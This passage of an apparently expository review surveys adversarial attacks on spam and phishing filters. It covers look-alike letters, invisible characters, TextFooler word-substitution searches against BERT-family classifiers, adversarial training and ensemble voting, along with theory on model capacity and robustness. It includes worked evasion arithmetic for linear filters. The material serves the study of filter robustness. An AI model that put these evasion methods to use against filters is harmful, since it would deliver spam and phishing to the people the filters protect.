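| Open-weight DistilBERT | 2.3% | 34.2% | 8.7% | 68.1% |
| Open-weight RoBERTa | 0.3% | 41.3% | 82.4% | 82.4% |
| BERT | 1.0% | 5.9% | 5.1% | 58.7% |
| fastText | 3.1% | 23.7% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| LSTM | 6.1% | 50.3% | 27.8% | 27.6% |
| CNN | 14.5% | 64.1% | 67.9% | 67.9% |
| Word-count support vector machine | 23.2% | 87.5% | 86.7% | 86.7% |

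There are no results under attack for the online services.

The word-count classifier missed exactly the same share of spam with either unseen disguise, as one would expect if the disguised words fall outside its vocabulary. Its low sensitivity did not help, because the words that disappeared were the evidence of spam. Pruthi and colleagues' attacker could alter only one or two words per review, so the word-level network could still use most of the evidence.

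BERT, in contrast, withstood invisible characters but not look-alike letters. RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, withstood neither. One likely reason is that BERT's standard tokeniser deletes most invisible characters before it splits the text, while RoBERTa's works on raw bytes and keeps them. If so, a few lines of cleaning code mattered more here than anything in the networks.

Classifiers given the same tokens can still differ in robustness. The LSTM, a network that reads words in order, and the CNN, which looks for short patterns of words, received the same word tokens, with one shared token for unknown words. The LSTM caught far more of the spam with look-alike letters, so the two must have learned to treat the unknown token differently.

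These figures are better for comparing each filter's results with and without disguise than for comparing different filters. RoBERTa missed 31.8% of the spam in the main test but only 0.3% of the undisguised messages in this one, while the support vector machine's miss rate rose from 9.5% to 23.2%. Miss rates on a random sample of a few hundred test messages shouldn't differ that much from those in the main test. The attacks also don't seem to have involved a search for each model's weak points. One small open-weight BERT caught 78.3% of the plain spam and 89.0% of the same spam with inserted letters, which illustrates Cormack's point that disguise can make spam easier to catch.

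### Training on some disguises and meeting others

Salman and colleagues retrained their BERT with disguised versions of a tenth of the spam. When the training covered all the disguises, BERT missed 0.5% of the spam with look-alike letters, down from 58.7%. It did slightly worse on ordinary messages, missing 1.3% of the spam instead of 1.1% and blocking 0.8% of the ham instead of 0.3%.

They then trained another copy on only two disguises, inserted letters and invisible characters, and tested it on the rest. It did nearly as well against other visible changes as the copy trained on everything. The largest gap was 2.3 percentage points, for inserted spaces, and for two disguises it did slightly better. But it missed 20.3% of the spam with look-alike letters, which is much better than 58.7% but still far from 0.5%.

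Training on inserted letters may have taught BERT to handle broken-up Latin-script words, which deletions and swaps also produce. Look-alike letters produce tokens from other alphabets, which that training didn't include. Character-level adversarial training therefore seems to protect only against disguises similar to those used in training.

Adversarial training worked surprisingly well here, given that it had barely helped in Pruthi and colleagues' tests. This is probably because Salman and colleagues tested the retrained BERT on disguised messages they had generated earlier, whereas Pruthi and colleagues' attacker searched for new weaknesses in the retrained model. The 0.5% miss rate therefore applies to a spammer who keeps using known tricks, and one who can query the filter would probably do better.

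### Several tokenisers and a single vote

A disguise that confuses one tokeniser may still leave useful evidence in the tokens another produces. Salman and colleagues cite earlier work which found that whether an attack on one text classifier also works on another depends more on the choice of tokens than on the network's design or size. They therefore combined several classifiers and blocked a message if at least one classified it as spam.

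With this rule, a message gets through only if every classifier misses it. fastText missed 66.6% of the spam with look-alike letters, the LSTM missed 27.6% and BERT missed 58.7%. If their mistakes were independent, all three would miss 0.666 × 0.276 × 0.587, or about 11%. In fact, all three missed 16.6%, so their mistakes overlap somewhat, but the combination missed less of this spam than any classifier alone.

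The voting rule strongly affected how many of these messages the three classifiers missed. They missed 54.6% when a majority had to vote spam and 81.6% when all three had to. Adding more classifiers made majority voting worse, since most of the new ones shared the same weakness.

Blocking on any one vote also means that the filter repeats every member's false alarms.

| Classifiers, one vote blocks | Missed, look-alike letters | Missed, ordinary spam | Ham blocked |
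|---|---|---|---|
| Three open-weight models | 54.8% | 7.3% | 0.8% |
| Seven open-weight models | 16.6% | 1.9% | 13.9% |
| fastText, LSTM and BERT | 16.6% | 0.4% | 2.9% |
| The same, with BERT trained on two disguises | 11.4% | 0.5% | 2.9% |
| All seven of their own classifiers | 15.0% | 0.2% | 11.4% |

One of the seven open-weight models, which blocks 13.0% of ham on its own, accounts for nearly all the ham that the group blocks. The LSTM alone blocks 2.9%, about as much as the group of three that includes it. The share of ham blocked therefore depends less on the number of classifiers than on the worst of them. The 11.4% in the last row looks wrong. A group's rate can't exceed the sum of its members' individual rates, and those of the seven classifiers in that row add up to only 6.4%.

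False alarms matter more when spam is rare. If 5% of messages are spam, about 14% of the messages blocked by the BERT trained on all disguises would be ham. The share would be 36% for the group of three with the partly trained BERT and 73% for the seven open-weight models. Salman and colleagues recommend majority or unanimous voting for channels that carry bank alerts and one-time passwords, where losing a legitimate message is especially harmful. But under those rules, more than half of the spam with look-alike letters got through.

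The single BERT trained on all disguises did better against look-alike letters than any of the groups, and it blocked less ham than most of them. A group is mainly useful against disguises that are not yet in the training data. The BERT trained on two disguises missed 20.3% of the spam with look-alike letters when used alone and 11.4% when grouped with fastText and the LSTM.

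## Why more capacity can help or hurt

In a linear filter, a good word (one typical of legitimate mail) lowers the spam score of every message by the same amount. A filter that can represent interactions between words can make this effect depend on the rest of the message, but it also has many more parameters that can be fitted poorly.

Most of the general theory about capacity and robustness comes from research on images. The image experiments described here date from 2014 to 2020 and used networks that are tiny by current standards, so they are now mainly of historical interest. The arguments behind them remain more relevant, though only some apply to text.

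### The fewest edits that change a verdict

An attacker who knows the weights of a linear filter can calculate the smallest successful attack exactly. Let m, the margin, be the amount by which a blocked message's score exceeds the threshold. Each edit open to the sender lowers the score by a fixed amount d. Adding a word with a weight of −3.00 gives d = 3.00, and removing a word with a weight of 1.10 gives d = 1.10. If the attacker sorts these amounts from largest to smallest, the fewest edits that get the message through is the smallest K for which

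d₁ + d₂ + … + d_K ≥ m

No other choice of K edits can lower the score more, because any K edits lower it by at most the sum of the K largest amounts.

In the toy filter, "refinance free" has a margin of 4.10. A sender who can only add words can lower the score by 3.00 with "meeting", 1.61 with "report" and 0.69 with "restructure". "Meeting" alone isn't enough, but "meeting" and "report" together lower the score by 4.61, so K is 2. Allowing synonym swaps wouldn't reduce K to 1, since the most effective swap, replacing "refinance" with "restructure", lowers the score by only 3.69.

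K depends on the margin and on the few largest weights that the sender can exploit, so a sender can still evade a filter that uses a million words by changing only two of them. This is why a few very negative weights made Lowd and Meek's logistic regression so easy to evade.

### Weights for pairs of words

The simplest way to add interactions is to give each pair of words a weight of its own, which counts only when both words are present:

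score = b + Σ w(i) · x(i) + Σ v(i, j) · x(i) · x(j)

Suppose the training data includes padded loan offers, and the filter has learned a weight of +3.00 for "refinance" together with "meeting". This weight cancels the −3.00 that "meeting" contributes by itself. Adding both "meeting" and "report" to "refinance free" now gives a score of 2.49 instead of −0.51, so the filter blocks the message. No combination of added words from the toy vocabulary now gets this message through. Unlike the non-negative constraint, the pair weight still lets "meeting" count as evidence of ham in messages that don't contain "refinance".

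Suppose a few newsletters from one bank contain both "refinance" and "complimentary", and no spam in the training data does. The filter can fit these newsletters by giving that pair a weight of −5.00. "Complimentary" had no effect on the score in the additive filter. Adding it to "refinance free" now lowers the score from 4.10 to −0.90, so the sender needs to add one word instead of two to get past the filter.

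| Message | Words only | With both pair weights |
|---|---|---|
| refinance free | 4.10 | 4.10 |
| refinance free meeting report | −0.51 | 2.49 |
| refinance free complimentary | 4.10 | −0.90 |
| refinance meeting report (a banker's note) | −1.61 | 1.39 |
| restructure free meeting | −2.59 | −2.59 |

The last two rows show two limits of the useful pair weight. It makes the filter block the banker's note, although a filter trained on that banker's mail would probably learn a smaller weight. It also has no effect once the sender replaces "refinance" with a synonym.

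Accidental pair weights are hard to avoid because there are so many pairs. A vocabulary of 10,000 words has about 50 million. If two words each occur independently in 0.1% of messages, they occur together in one message in a million. A training set of 500,000 messages, the size of Lowd and Meek's, would contain an average of 0.5 messages with both words. Regularisation can keep the weights of rare pairs near zero, but it suppresses useful pairs as well as accidental ones.

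Pair weights also make evasion harder. The effect of adding a word now depends on which words the message already contains, so a list of good words that works for a loan offer may fail for a diet advertisement. An attacker who knows the weights can still find the best single word by calculating each word's effect. But added words interact with one another, so sorting them by individual effect no longer gives the best combination, and the proof behind Lowd and Meek's search algorithm no longer applies.

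### Linear and quadratic classifiers

The first general theorems on this question came from Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*. They define a classifier's robustness as the average size of the smallest change that flips its verdict, measured as the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between the original and the altered input. For a linear classifier with two equally common classes and no constant term, they proved that

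robustness ≤ ½ · (distance between the class averages) + 2 · M · (error rate)

where M is a limit on the size of any input. If the two classes have similar averages, an accurate linear classifier can't be robust, however it is trained.

They also proved a limit on the robustness of quadratic classifiers, whose score is a weighted sum of products of two features. This limit depends on how much the average products differ between the classes, and assumes the classifier isn't too biased towards one class. Two classes can have nearly the same averages but very different average products, so the limit is often higher. But a quadratic classifier may fall far short of this upper limit.

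One example uses tiny images that contain either a vertical or a horizontal line, with the vertical ones slightly brighter. A linear classifier can separate the two kinds perfectly, but only by brightness. In four-pixel images, where each pixel is shifted up by 0.05 for vertical lines and down by 0.05 for horizontal ones, a change of size 0.1 is enough to alter its classification. A quadratic classifier can detect the line's direction by multiplying neighbouring pixel values, and altering its classification takes a change of about 0.71.

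Fawzi and colleagues then trained support vector machines of increasing flexibility to distinguish handwritten fours from fives and, separately, photographs of aeroplanes from those of cars. The two radial classifiers in the table score an input by its distance from training examples, and the narrow one is more flexible.

| Classifier | Digits: error | Digits: robustness | Photographs: error | Photographs: robustness |
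|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 7.0% | 0.08 | 21.3% | 0.04 |
| Quadratic | 1.0% | 0.19 | 15.3% | 0.03 |
| Cubic | 0.6% | 0.24 | 15.0% | 0.04 |
| Radial, wide | 1.1% | 0.16 | 16.0% | 0.04 |
| Radial, narrow | 0.5% | 0.32 | 13.1% | 0.06 |

For comparison, the average distance to the nearest image of the other class was 0.72 for the digits and 0.39 for the photographs. Flexibility clearly helped with the digits but made little difference with the photographs, where the quadratic classifier was slightly less robust than the linear one. In a further test with small neural networks of similar accuracy, adding a second layer made them more robust, a third layer added little, and widening a one-layer network had almost no effect.

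The theorems also apply to word counts, but Euclidean distance is a poor measure of a sender's effort. The toy filter's boundary is only 0.87 away from "refinance free", but the shortest route there would remove 0.55 of "refinance" and 0.20 of "free", then add 0.55 of "meeting", 0.30 of "report" and 0.13 of "restructure". Messages can't contain fractions of words. Adding or removing one whole word is already a change of size 1, and the sender needs two such changes. As with the line images, a classifier can be perfectly accurate on unaltered inputs by using a feature that is easy to change, and a more flexible classifier can use one that is harder to change.

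### Many small changes

Before this work, some researchers had blamed adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake, on the extreme non-linearity of neural networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the networks are too linear. If an attacker can change each of n features by a small amount ε, and the average absolute weight is w, the attacker can shift a linear score by

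ε · w · n

If a linear classifier has 10,000 features with an average absolute weight of 0.02, changing every feature by ε = 0.25 can shift its score by 50. The fast gradient sign method exploits this by moving every pixel of an image by ε in whichever direction increases the model's error. On a logistic regression trained to tell threes from sevens, the attack raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

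A sender can't change 10,000 words by a quarter each. The closest equivalent is to add a long passage of words that each weakly indicate legitimate mail, because their small weights add up in the same way. Filters that divide word counts by the message's length are closer to the image case, because adding text slightly shrinks every existing feature.

The capacity a spam filter needs depends on which edits the sender can make. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that linear models lack the capacity to resist adversarial examples, because a linear score can't stay constant around each training example and still separate the classes. A neural network with one sufficiently large hidden layer can represent a function that does both, though training may not find it. For text, their conclusion about linear models is too strong. If a linear filter has no negative weights, adding words can raise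 a message's spam score but never lower it, so a sender who only adds words can't get a detected message past the filter.

They also found that low-capacity models can respond to an attack very differently. A radial basis function (RBF) network is confident only about inputs close to a stored centre. Their simplest RBF network misclassified 55.4% of the attacked digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits. A shallow linear classifier misclassified 99.9% of the attacked digits with an average confidence of 79.3%, and a deeper network misclassified 89.4% with an average confidence of 97.6%. They had trouble training deeper networks that resisted attacks in the same way as the RBF network. *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited* (2018) later reported that relatively few adversarial examples transfer between deep RBF networks and ordinary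 image networks.

Low confidence helps a spam filter only if the filter handles doubtful messages sensibly. If the stored centres are known spam, an altered message looks unfamiliar and the filter delivers it. If they are known ham, the filter blocks the altered message, along with legitimate mail on any new subject. A third verdict, such as the "unsure" label in SpamBayes, avoids both mistakes but leaves the decision to the user.

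Another of their experiments bears on the idea that probabilistic filters are naturally resistant. When they attacked a generative model, the same type of model as naive Bayes, its error on handwritten digits rose from 0.88% to 97.5%. They concluded that being generative isn't enough to make a model robust, although some other form of generative training might help.

### Capacity, complexity and training

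Adversarial training can demand more capacity than ordinary training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe it as choosing the parameters θ that minimise the average loss after the worst permitted change:

minimise over θ: average of [ maximum over permitted changes δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

A straight line that separates two sets of points may still cut through the region of permitted changes around some of them. Keeping each region entirely on the correct side may require a much more complicated boundary.

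"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" tested whether larger networks resist attacks better by repeatedly doubling the size of a small network for classifying handwritten digits. The smallest networks could learn the task well from unaltered images, but when trained against a strong attack that takes many small steps, they learned to give the same answer for every image. Larger networks learned to resist the attack. Under the strongest attack tested, the best digit network classified 89.3% of images correctly, and the best network for small colour photographs classified 45.8% correctly.

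The formula also applies to text, where the permitted changes could be any additions to a message. A linear filter can then be fully robust only if it has no negative weights, and Fleshman and colleagues measured how much accuracy this loses. Extra capacity allows the pair weight of +3.00, which stops "meeting" from working as a good word in loan offers while preserving its value elsewhere.

With ordinary training, a less complex classifier can be safer. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) relates vulnerability to the gradient, which measures how steeply the loss rises as each feature changes. For small changes, an attacker can raise the loss by at most about ε times the size of the gradient, where ε is the limit on the size of the change. If the limit is on the total amount of change, the attacker does best by altering the features with the steepest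 gradients, which for a linear filter is the sorting rule again.

Demontis and colleagues trained a more complex and a less complex version of several classifiers on handwritten eights and nines, mostly by weakening or strengthening the regularisation. The two versions had similar accuracy on unaltered digits. For each type of classifier, the less complex version had smaller gradients and was less vulnerable. They warn that such comparisons are valid only within one type of classifier, so a linear classifier with larger gradients than a neural network isn't necessarily more vulnerable.

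A spammer who can't see the target filter can also practise on a substitute model. Simpler models tend to make better substitutes because their weak points depend less on the particular training data, so the spammer might benefit from using a strongly regularised one.

These findings are compatible with those of Mądry and colleagues because the two groups measured different things. Mądry and colleagues measured capacity by the size of the network. Demontis and colleagues use "complexity" to mean how closely a model can fit its training data, which regularisation reduces without removing parameters. A large, strongly regularised network can therefore have high capacity and low complexity. In the filter with pair weights, capacity makes weights of both +3.00 and −5.00 possible, and stronger regularisation would shrink the −5.00 weight, which came from a handful of newsletters.

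### Two opposite claims about capacity

*Security Matters* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2018), a survey of the field, calls it widely accepted that shallow models are more vulnerable than deep ones. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (Sun, Zhu and Lin, 2019) concludes instead that increasing a network's capacity brings no "real robustness". Another survey, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), however, describes work that found weak, shallow classifiers just as susceptible as strong, deep ones.

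Li et al. rely mainly on Goodfellow et al. and Mądry et al. But Goodfellow et al.'s argument is about what deep networks could represent. In their experiments, the deeper network still misclassified 89.4% of attacked digits before adversarial training, which is hardly a useful improvement on the shallower network's 99.9%. Li et al. also repeat Mądry et al.'s phrase "capacity alone helps", which referred only to single-step attacks.

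Sun and colleagues widened networks trained on unaltered images. The wider networks withstood more of the simpler attacks, which follow the gradient, but remained vulnerable to the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest successful change by optimising a different objective. The gradients shrank as the networks grew, which may have kept the simpler attacks from finding weaknesses that were still there.

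Sun and colleagues' conclusion doesn't extend to adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained networks correctly classified 94.0% of digits and 46.8% of photographs under a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, although that version limited the change to each pixel. Sun and colleagues' results also give some support to the claim that more capacity helps. Their neural networks withstood every attack better than logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, but the linear models were also less accurate on unaltered images, which complicates the comparison.

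Both claims are therefore too general. Extra capacity can make a classifier more robust if training rewards robustness, and an attack that fails against a larger model may just be too weak to find that model's mistakes. The amount of data also matters. In Sun and colleagues' tests with ordinary training, robustness fell as they added images, then rose once there were enough, though many of the extra images came from a generator. More training mail should likewise correct some accidental pair weights, but it won't include examples of attacks nobody has tried yet.

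None of this work tested spam filters, and it can't predict how robustness to altered spam changes with the size of a language model.

### Features a person would ignore

*A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Gao and Qi, 2016) attributes a classifier's lack of robustness to its features. It compares the classifier with an oracle, usually a person, whose judgement defines the correct label. A classifier is "strong-robust" if it almost always gives the same label to two inputs that the oracle considers close together and labels alike.

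One unnecessary feature is provably enough to destroy a classifier's strong-robustness, because an attacker can change that feature, which the oracle ignores, until the verdict flips. The theorem assumes that the classifier uses all of the oracle's features and at least one more, that both sets of features are continuous numbers to which ordinary distance measures apply, and that the classifier's verdict rarely jumps between nearby points. A classifier that lacks some of the oracle's features and has no extra ones can be strong-robust but not accurate.

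A person who sees a loan offer followed by the minutes of a meeting still recognises the offer, so the minutes are unnecessary in this sense. But words like "meeting" help a filter classify unaltered mail, as Jorgensen and colleagues showed by testing without them. Text filters also lack a necessary feature, which is whether the message was mass-mailed. Wang and colleagues expect a classifier that uses unnecessary features and lacks a necessary one to be neither strong-robust nor fully accurate.

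The theorem doesn't apply literally to word counts, because a word is either present or absent. It also doesn't account for how many changes an attacker needs, so it doesn't distinguish between a filter that one word can defeat and one that takes a thousand. In practice, a feature with zero weight does no harm. A larger model can represent features closer to the ones a person uses, but it can also learn more unnecessary ones.

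### Reacting to too much and ignoring too much

A classifier can also fail by ignoring a change that matters. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) calls this excessive invariance, the opposite of reacting to changes that don't matter.

Researchers tested a digit classifier with a mathematical proof that, for 87% of the test images, it would keep the correct label if each pixel changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then made changes within that limit that turned some digits into others. On 100 images altered by a program, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with human viewers 63% of the time. On 50 images altered by hand, it agreed with human viewers 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed the original label even for images that no longer showed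 the original digit.

Trying to make a classifier more robust can make it miss changes that alter the correct label. When changing a small number of pixels made people read a digit differently, an ordinary network agreed with their new reading 80% of the time, while five networks designed to resist attacks agreed 27% to 58% of the time. When Tramèr and colleagues trained networks against larger and larger changes, the networks became worse at detecting when the digit itself had changed.

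The underlying problem is that small changes can alter the meaning while large ones preserve it. This is why guarantees for small distances don't cover paraphrase. Suppose that distance is the number of words added or removed, and compare three messages:

| Message | Distance from "refinance free" | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| refinance free | 0 | spam |
| refinance meeting (a note between bankers) | 2 | ham |
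| restructure complimentary (the same offer) | 4 | spam |

If the filter guaranteed the same verdict for every message within distance 2 of "refinance free", it would have to block the bankers' note, and the guarantee still wouldn't cover the reworded offer. Extending the guarantee to distance 4 would cover the offer but also much more ham. A full paraphrase of a long message may change nearly every word, so a distance large enough to cover it would also cover almost any other message of similar length.

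A better measure of distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that a perfect one is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. Under a perfect measure, messages with the same correct label would always be closer to each other than to any message with a different label, so a filter could classify every message correctly by copying the label of the nearest known message. Sentence embeddings can only approximate such a measure.

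A filter can still have a useful guarantee for a specific list of changes, such as the misspellings covered by Jones and colleagues' codes. Paraphrases are harder because nobody can list them all. Training can at least include both reworded spam that keeps its label and lightly edited messages whose label changes. Tramèr and colleagues found that training digit classifiers to ignore small rotations and shifts made their labels match people's more often, though networks trained to withstand large changes still did worse than an undefended one. For text, they point to a 2019 study by Kaushik and colleagues, in which people changed a document's meaning with as few edits as possible.

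## Neural classifiers and word-count filters under the same attacks

A fine-tuned classifier is a pretrained network trained further on labelled spam and legitimate messages. Researchers have attacked both fine-tuned classifiers and word-count filters in several studies, and their results disagree. Much of the disagreement comes from how they attacked each model.

### What fine-tuning adds and exposes

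A network like BERT turns each token into a list of numbers, its representation, and revises these lists layer by layer. At each layer, a token's new representation depends on those of the other tokens in the message. The last layer is usually a plain linear classifier:

score = b + w · h(message)

Here h(message) is the list of numbers that the network computes for the whole message. The formula looks like logistic regression, but instead of word counts, the features are learned functions of the entire text.

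As in Word2Vec, related words tend to get similar representations, so the classifier can apply what it learns about "refinance" to "restructure", even if no spam in the training data contains "restructure". The effect of a word can also depend on its neighbours. For example, "restructure" can be evidence of spam next to "your monthly payments" and evidence of ham next to "the sales department".

The clearest test of the first advantage comes from *Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection* (Chiuseni, Bahizire and colleagues, 2026), which swapped key phrases in English and Swahili phishing texts for their equivalents in the other language. A random forest using word counts, which averages many decision trees, fell from an F1 score of 0.94 to 0.28, while a multilingual version of BERT fell only from 0.94 to 0.92. XGBoost used the same word counts and fell from 0.90 to 0.67, so the loss also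 depends on how widely a classifier spreads its reliance across words.

A fine-tuned classifier's score changes with every edit, so an attacker who sees the score can measure how much each word matters. An attacker who has the weights can use gradients to estimate the effect of many replacements at once. But the attacker usually has to repeat the search for effective edits for each message.

### Searching for substitutes one word at a time

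TextFooler, the best-known search of this kind, dates from 2019. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, designed it for an attacker who can submit texts and see the model's scores but not its weights. The program first deletes each word in turn and records how far the score for the correct label drops:

importance of a word = score of the full text − score without that word

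If the deletion changes the verdict, the formula also counts the gain in the new label's score. The program then takes the words in order of importance, skipping function words such as "the". For each one, it collects up to 50 words with similar embeddings and discards those that have a different part of speech or change the sentence's estimated meaning too much. It tests the remaining words on the model. If any of them changes the verdict, the program keeps the one closest in meaning and stops. Otherwise it keeps the one that lowers the score most and moves on to the next word.

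In the toy filter, the search would start with "refinance", the word with the largest weight, and replace it with "restructure". The filter would still block the message, so the search would then replace "free" with "complimentary", which would get the message through. An additive filter's importance scores are its weights, but a neural filter's scores apply only to the message being attacked, and each substitution can change the importance of the remaining words.

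Jin and colleagues attacked three networks on five classification tasks, none of them spam filtering. The table shows accuracy before and after the attack.

| Task | CNN | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 78.0% → 2.8% | 80.7% → 3.1% | 86.0% → 11.5% |
| Long film reviews | 89.2% → 0.0% | 89.8% → 0.3% | 90.9% → 13.6% |
| Business reviews | 93.8% → 1.1% | 96.0% → 2.1% | 97.0% → 6.6% |
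| News topics | 91.5% → 1.5% | 91.3% → 3.8% | 94.2% → 12.5% |
| Fake news | 96.7% → 15.9% | 94.0% → 16.4% | 97.8% → 19.3% |

Pretraining made BERT the hardest model to fool in every task, but the attack still fooled it on most texts. On the long reviews, the search changed 6.1% of the words and used 1,134 queries on average against BERT, compared with 3.5% and 524 against the CNN.

The search depends on the classifier's scores. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but picked them at random, BERT still classified 68.3% of the short reviews correctly, compared with 11.5% when scores guided the choice. Hiding scores from senders should therefore make this attack much harder, although an attacker could still search using only the classifier's verdicts or practise on another model.

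Two people checked samples of the texts that Jin and colleagues had altered. For short reviews altered to fool the LSTM, their labels matched the original labels 92% of the time. For BERT, they checked a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and their labels matched 85% of the time. Some of BERT's apparent mistakes may therefore be texts whose meaning changed.

The fake-news results also show that the direction of an attack matters. Jin and colleagues found it easy to make a real article pass for fake and much harder to do the reverse. A spammer only needs to make spam pass for ham, so an average over both directions could overstate or understate the danger.

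### Examples made for another model

Jin and colleagues also tested how well their attacks transfer to other models, using long reviews that had fooled one of their networks. BERT correctly classified 90.2% of the reviews that had fooled the CNN and 87.9% of those that had fooled the LSTM. When the attack targeted BERT directly, BERT's accuracy was 13.6%.

The same model can therefore appear to withstand almost all altered texts or almost none, depending on which model the attacker designed them to fool. The CNN was weak against direct attack, but it correctly classified 84.1% of the reviews altered to fool BERT.

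*On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* (2020) reports that attacks transfer better within a model family than between families. BERT and its relatives were more robust than other networks to adversarial examples made using other models. One possible explanation is that they spread their attention over more words, so changing a few is less likely to change the classification. A spammer who crafts attacks on a substitute model similar to the target, for instance one built from the same pretrained network, should therefore do better than these cross-family results suggest.

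A fair comparison would let an attacker search against each filter with the same number of queries. It would also set each filter's threshold to block the same share of legitimate messages, and have people check that the altered messages still work as spam. Testing every filter on the same altered messages is useful for measuring robustness to known attacks, but it favours filters that differ from the model used to create those messages.

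Attack success rates are also hard to interpret unless the classifier worked before the attack. Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow (2025), in *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models*, report that TextFooler succeeded 93.75% of the time against BERT and never against RoBERTa or Flan-T5, a language model from Google. But BERT's accuracy fell from 48% to 3%, and 48% is no better than guessing on a task with two equally common classes. The BERT result is therefore weak evidence about how a working classifier would respond. A success rate of 0% needs similar care, because an attack can't change the output of a model that gives every text the same label.

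### Shallow and deep filters for text messages

The text messages that Salman and colleagues used in 2026 come from an earlier study by the same group, first posted in 2022 and later revised. That study compared 31 classifiers, from support vector machines to BERT. The researchers listed the 200 most frequent spam keywords and altered them wherever they appeared in a separate set of spam. They used the same alterations for all the classifiers. They also paraphrased the messages with a commercial tool and with synonyms.

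The table shows the share of this spam that each of seven classifiers caught. The blocked-ham column comes from the study's main test. The study gives no look-alike results for two of the classifiers.

| Classifier | Ham blocked | No attack | Paraphrase | Look-alike letters | Spaces inside words | Random letter changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-count support vector machine | 1.0% | 80.9% | 51.1% | – | 28.4% | 35.6% |
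| Support vector machine on Word2Vec | 1.6% | 83.1% | 76.0% | 33.3% | 11.6% | 39.6% |
| LSTM | 0.8% | 75.1% | 53.3% | 42.2% | 9.8% | 56.0% |
| CNN | 1.2% | 74.2% | 50.7% | 34.1% | 7.6% | 50.7% |
| BERT | 0.5% | 89.8% | 77.8% | 68.4% | 24.9% | 69.8% |
| DistilBERT | 0.3% | 95.1% | 83.6% | 78.7% | 43.1% | 76.0% |
| RoBERTa | 0.1% | 92.9% | 83.6% | – | 51.6% | 89.3% |

The study concludes that deep models are more robust than shallow ones. That holds for the pretrained transformers in most of these tests. They also blocked less ham, so their advantage doesn't come from a lower threshold. The conclusion is much less clear for the LSTM and the CNN, which caught fewer messages with spaced-out keywords than the word-count classifier did and about the same number of paraphrased messages.

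Pretraining explains the paraphrase results better than depth does. The support vector machine, a shallow classifier, lost 7 percentage points with pretrained Word2Vec embeddings and 30 with word counts. The LSTM and the CNN, which learned their word representations from the labelled messages alone, lost 22 and 24 points.

A one-class support vector machine, a shallow classifier trained only on spam and using three-word sequences, blocked 98.8% of the ham in the main test. Its catch rate under attack therefore means little, although it was higher than those of the classifiers above. It caught 96.4% of the spam with random letter changes, up from 66.2% of the unaltered messages.

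The study used alterations fixed in advance, so it measures resistance to a spammer who uses the same edits against every filter. An attacker who searched for each classifier's weak points could have found more damaging edits against any of them. Random edits not restricted to spam keywords had little effect on most of the classifiers.

Chiuseni and colleagues adapted their attacks only to the two transformers, multilingual BERT and XLM-RoBERTa. For the random forest, XGBoost and a CNN-LSTM network, they had Google's Gemini alter messages without regard to the classifier. Such untargeted changes lowered the transformers' F1 score by less than 3%. They then concentrated the changes on the tokens to which each transformer gave the most attention.

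The transformers' F1 scores fell less than the random forest's under both attacks. The strongest disguises, such as look-alike letters and misspellings, lowered F1 from 0.94 to 0.04 for the random forest and from 0.94 to 0.80 for multilingual BERT. Adding and removing spaces instead lowered it to 0.10 for the random forest and 0.64 for multilingual BERT. XLM-RoBERTa had the highest F1 on unaltered messages, 0.96, but fell below multilingual BERT under both attacks, to 0.73 with the disguises and 0.62 with the spacing changes.

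However, the attacks weren't equal, because the strongest attack on the transformers altered ten tokens per message, which may differ from the amount of text Gemini altered for the other classifiers. Attention is also an imperfect guide to what influences a verdict, as Chiuseni and colleagues acknowledge, so a search guided by scores might have done more damage. The test set contained only about 71 phishing messages. The gap between 0.04 and 0.80 is too large for the small sample to explain, but the ranking of the two transformers could easily change with a different sample.

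### Six neural filters on the same email

*A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2025) compares six neural filters on the SpamAssassin, Enron and TREC 2007 public mail collections. Five learned only from labelled mail: an LSTM, a CNN, a dense network (in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer), an LSTM with an attention layer, and a small transformer. The sixth, DistilBERT, was pretrained.

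They selected words to alter in three ways. The most damaging was to submit each word to the LSTM alone and record how spam-like the LSTM rated it, a score they call the spam weight. This takes one query per word and produces a reusable list, much like the query attacks on linear filters. The other two methods used the attention layer's weights and the effect of replacing each word in the LSTM's input with an unknown token. The altered words amounted to 3% of the Enron collection.

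The table shows accuracy on the Enron mail. The researchers chose the deleted, misspelled and replaced words, and the added sentences, by spam weight.

| Filter | No attack | Words deleted | Letters inserted | Synonyms | Sentences added | New mail by GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 98.6% | 65.4% | 64.4% | 96.3% | 85.3% | 45.6% |
| Dense network | 98.4% | 79.6% | 79.4% | 96.8% | 60.4% | 32.2% |
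| CNN | 98.9% | 77.6% | 77.1% | 97.1% | 57.8% | 39.5% |
| LSTM with attention | 99.1% | 80.5% | 79.9% | 97.4% | 87.6% | 39.8% |
| Transformer | 97.2% | 85.7% | 85.4% | 96.6% | 53.7% | 39.6% |
| DistilBERT | 97.3% | 81.3% | 63.7% | 93.8% | 69.2% | 71.0% |

The filters ranked differently under different attacks. The transformer did best against deleted words and inserted letters, and worst against added sentences. DistilBERT was the weakest filter against inserted letters and synonyms, but by far the best on the new mail. About half of the test messages were ham, so 64% accuracy is not much better than guessing.

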